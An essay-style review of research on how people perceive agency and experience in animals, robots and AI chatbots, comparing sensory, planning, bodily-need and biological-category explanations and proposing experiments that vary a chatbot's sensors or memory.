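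A general dimension can't be ruled out just by showing that an ability affects one rating more than the other, because one questionnaire may simply be more sensitive. It does require the effects to keep the same proportions. Suppose each creature has a single score for how much mind it has, and both ratings rise in a straight line with that score. Writing *A* for agency, *E* for experience and Δ for the change an ability makes, we get

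$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{memory}}A}{\Delta_{\text{memory}}E}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{sight}}A}{\Delta_{\text{sight}}E}$$

If a single score determines both ratings, and memory raises agency by 0.6 points and experience by 0.3, then sight must also raise agency twice as much as experience. If sight raises experience by 0.5 points, it must raise agency by 1.0. Finding no change in agency would refute the single score.

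The researchers could test the effect of biological category by telling half the participants that the discs are tiny animals and the other half that they are robots. If people respond only to the category, only the label will change the ratings. In another version, some discs could slow down until they eat, which would show whether a visible bodily need raises ratings of experience for "robots" too. To test the effect of human likeness, a separate group could rate how much each creature behaves like a person. The researchers could then check whether the abilities still predict the agency and experience ratings after accounting for human likeness.

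A flexible model can fit almost any set of average ratings for only eight creatures. It would be fairer to fit each model to seven creatures and test how well it predicts the ratings of the eighth.

*Perceived AGI* proposes the reverse test, which would keep a chatbot's memory and planning fixed and change only how it comes across in conversation, for example whether it admits uncertainty or seems attached to a particular user. If people then see more mind in the chatbot, its manner affects their perception independently of its memory and planning. The proposal has no participant data yet, but other researchers have compared machines in ways that bear on the same question.

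### Sensors and planning in real machines

Machines are useful here because they differ in whether they have cameras and whether they plan, but none of them needs food. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* has the widest comparison, in which 975 US adults each saw 13 of 26 entities, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. They rated each entity's agency (how far it could make plans and control itself) and experience (how far it could feel pain and pleasure) on scales from 0 to 100.

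The 14 AI systems' average agency ratings ranged from 21.85 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39.42 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. An adult human averaged 93.72 and a rock 4.01. The AI systems' average experience ratings ranged from 4.86 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.87 for Jennie, while an adult human averaged 96.93.

Having sensors did not predict the experience ratings well. Participants read that a Tesla self-driving car could recognize traffic lights, but they rated it about as high on experience as DALL-E, which turns text into images. The Roomba, which finds its way around furniture, scored slightly below Cicero and AlphaZero, which only play games. Jennie, which responds to touch and sound, scored highest, and this fits sensory access. But the researchers suggest that it scored highest because it looks like a puppy and exists to comfort people.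 Replika, a companion chatbot that talks in text, also scored above the car.

Planning was a better guide to agency. Cicero and AlphaZero, which are good at strategy, had the highest ratings of the AI systems. A hard drive scored below every AI system despite its huge memory, which supports counting only memory that guides action. However, Sophia, a humanoid robot that can hold simple conversations, scored close to Cicero and AlphaZero, even though its description gave no sign of much planning. An ant scored higher than all 14 systems, although AlphaZero looks much further ahead in chess than an ant ever does.

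Participants also read descriptions of what most of these systems could do. They read that Cicero could "negotiate, cooperate, and use deceptive strategies", so the study can't separate the effect of Cicero's planning from the effect of that description. The researchers say their results don't explain why the ratings differ.

Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, asked 500 people in Japan to rate seven targets on the original 18 capacities. A robot and a supercomputer both scored higher on agency than an adult friend. The supercomputer's appearance can't explain its score, because the study used no pictures. Its reputation for computing power might explain it, though US participants have not rated machines above adults in this way. All 18 capacities also loaded strongly on the first component, which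 accounted for 63.4% of the variance, giving some support to a general dimension.

Takahashi and colleagues point out that asking whether a robot can feel hunger may measure what people know about robots rather than the impression a particular robot makes. Someone could strongly feel that a lifelike android is hungry and still answer no. So they also had people place each target between pairs of adjectives, such as "cold" and "warm". The emotional impressions correlated with experience at r = 0.80. Adding such pairs to the eight-creature test would show whether sight changes people's impressions even when it doesn't change their answers about pain.

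Another experiment kept both the decisions and the claimed sensors the same. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), 48 people in Japan played a money game against a human, a small robot and a computer. All three partners made their choices in random order. The researchers told participants that the robot and the computer each used AI and read their facial expressions through a camera. The robot also greeted them, nodded and moved its neck now and then.

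After the game, participants rated the robot higher on agency than the computer, a difference that neither the choices nor the cameras can explain. But the difference was small (*t* = 2.06) and would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three partners. The human scored far above both machines on experience and, surprisingly, below the robot on agency. The higher experience score could reflect human likeness, a biological body or bodily needs, so it doesn't help choose between these explanations.

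### Changing only the description

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) came closer to the crossed design. In four experiments with 2,702 US adults, they described a fictional AI assistant called Corion. The autonomous version could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and the sentient version had "unlimited sensing capacities" and a wide range of moods. Participants rated Corion's autonomy and sentience from 0 to 100, using questions similar to those for agency and experience.

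The descriptions in the first two experiments mentioned only one of the two capacities, and people inferred the other. Describing Corion as autonomous raised its autonomy rating by 63 points and its sentience rating by 30. Describing it as sentient raised its sentience rating by 63 points and its autonomy rating by 37.

The other two experiments told participants about both capacities, in all four combinations. The side effects became much smaller:

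| Effect, in standard deviations | One capacity described | Both capacities described |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy on perceived sentience | 1.30 | About 0.25 |
| Sentience on perceived autonomy | 1.64 | About 0.44 |

Each description still changed its own rating by at least 2.5 standard deviations. A single score for how much mind Corion has can't produce this pattern, because the descriptions changed the two ratings in very different proportions. The remaining effects on the other rating are larger than the 0.2 limit suggested for the creatures, so the prediction of no effect at all may be too strong. The results also suggest that viewers of the eight creatures need to see clearly which abilities each one lacks. Otherwise, they may assume that a creature with a good memory also has good eyes.

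This is still weak evidence for the definitions. Participants who read that Corion "does not have moods or emotions" gave it low ratings for feeling, which mostly shows that they had read the description. The sentient version also combined sensing with feeling, so it is unclear whether better sensors alone would have made people think that Corion could feel pain. The description of autonomy also implied sensing, because Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature. Some of the 30-point rise in perceived sentience may come from that example.

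Descriptions can also raise both ratings. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants given a description meant to make an AI seem to have a mind rated it higher than a control group did on agency (3.50 compared with 2.76) and experience (2.21 compared with 1.23). In standard deviations, the effect on experience was nearly twice the effect on agency, although the experience rating stayed low.

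### Voice, looks and conversation

People's ratings of a machine can change a great deal when the machine hardly changes. In *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, 1,094 people watched two videos of a gelatin robot that sways when air enters its two chambers. In one video it talked with a person, and in the other it responded with baby-like sounds. The talking version received much higher agency ratings (effect size *r* = 0.80), and the babyish version received much higher experience ratings (*r* = 0.72).

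The definitions predict this kind of crossover, but neither sensors nor planning produced it. The robot's eyes were drawings in edible ink, a computer played its voice through a speaker under the table, and its list of parts includes no camera or microphone. Someone who favors the complexity definition could reasonably reply that speech leads viewers to imagine a mind with more memory and planning, but the researchers didn't ask viewers what they thought the robot could remember or plan. Sensory access is harder to defend here, because viewers have no obvious reason to think that a robot senses more when it sounds like a baby. Bodily needs fit better, since babies are often hungry.

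With language models, too, researchers have mostly varied what the system says. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) looked for features of a model's text that predict how conscious it seems. Self-reflection raised perceived consciousness in 39 of 82 statistically significant regression models, and emotion raised it in 35. Displays of knowledge lowered it in 39. If people judged consciousness by how much a mind represents, displays of knowledge should have raised their ratings.

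The topic of a conversation also affects how people perceive a chatbot. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people held more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. The chatbots seemed more human when discussing personal topics, such as relationship advice, than objective ones. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people used a chatbot for a month, and its persistent questions about their feelings made it seem more intentional.

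More talk about feelings doesn't always make a system seem more human. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, gave 193 students a scripted session with an AI counselor that looked either like a machine or like a person. Students thought the machine-like counselor was less human when it disclosed deep emotions instead of shallow ones. Deep disclosure didn't have this effect for the human-like counselor. So appearance affects how people take the same words, and a model that only adds up cues wouldn't capture this.

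These four studies measured consciousness, human likeness or intention, not agency and experience separately. The studies that used both ratings suggest that people remain very skeptical about feelings in AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US adults about the generative AI systems they use in daily life, and 66% gave zero for both pain and pleasure. With so many answers at the bottom of the scale, a real difference between a system with a camera and one without could be hard to detect. Answers to the two agency questions, about planning and self-control, were much less consistent with each other than answers to the two experience questions (reliability of 0.60 compared with 0.92). Some people may think that a language model can plan but can't control itself, and a single agency score would hide that distinction.

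Talking to a chatbot may not much change how people rate AI's agency and experience. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, participants had a friendly 15-minute conversation with a Replika companion called Jackie. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience before the conversation, and rated Jackie at 3.92 and 2.29 afterward. Because the first ratings were of AI in general, the difference doesn't measure a change of mind about Jackie. Still, the conversation did not persuade participants that Jackie could feel more than other AI systems.

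Biological category explains this skepticism fairly well. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that many people see some chance that language models are conscious but generally attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things. Even Jennie, the AI system with the highest experience rating, scored far below an ant. Bodily needs would also explain this gap, because ants have to eat and chatbots don't.

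None of these studies changed a language model's sensors or memory while keeping its conversation the same. Researchers could give half of a chatbot's users a version with a camera and, in a separate test, give half a version that remembers earlier sessions. The chatbot's tone and claims about itself would stay the same throughout. If people judge experience by sensory access, the camera should raise their ratings of the chatbot's capacity for pain and pleasure. If they judge it by bodily needs, the camera should make the chatbot seem better at seeing but no more able to suffer.
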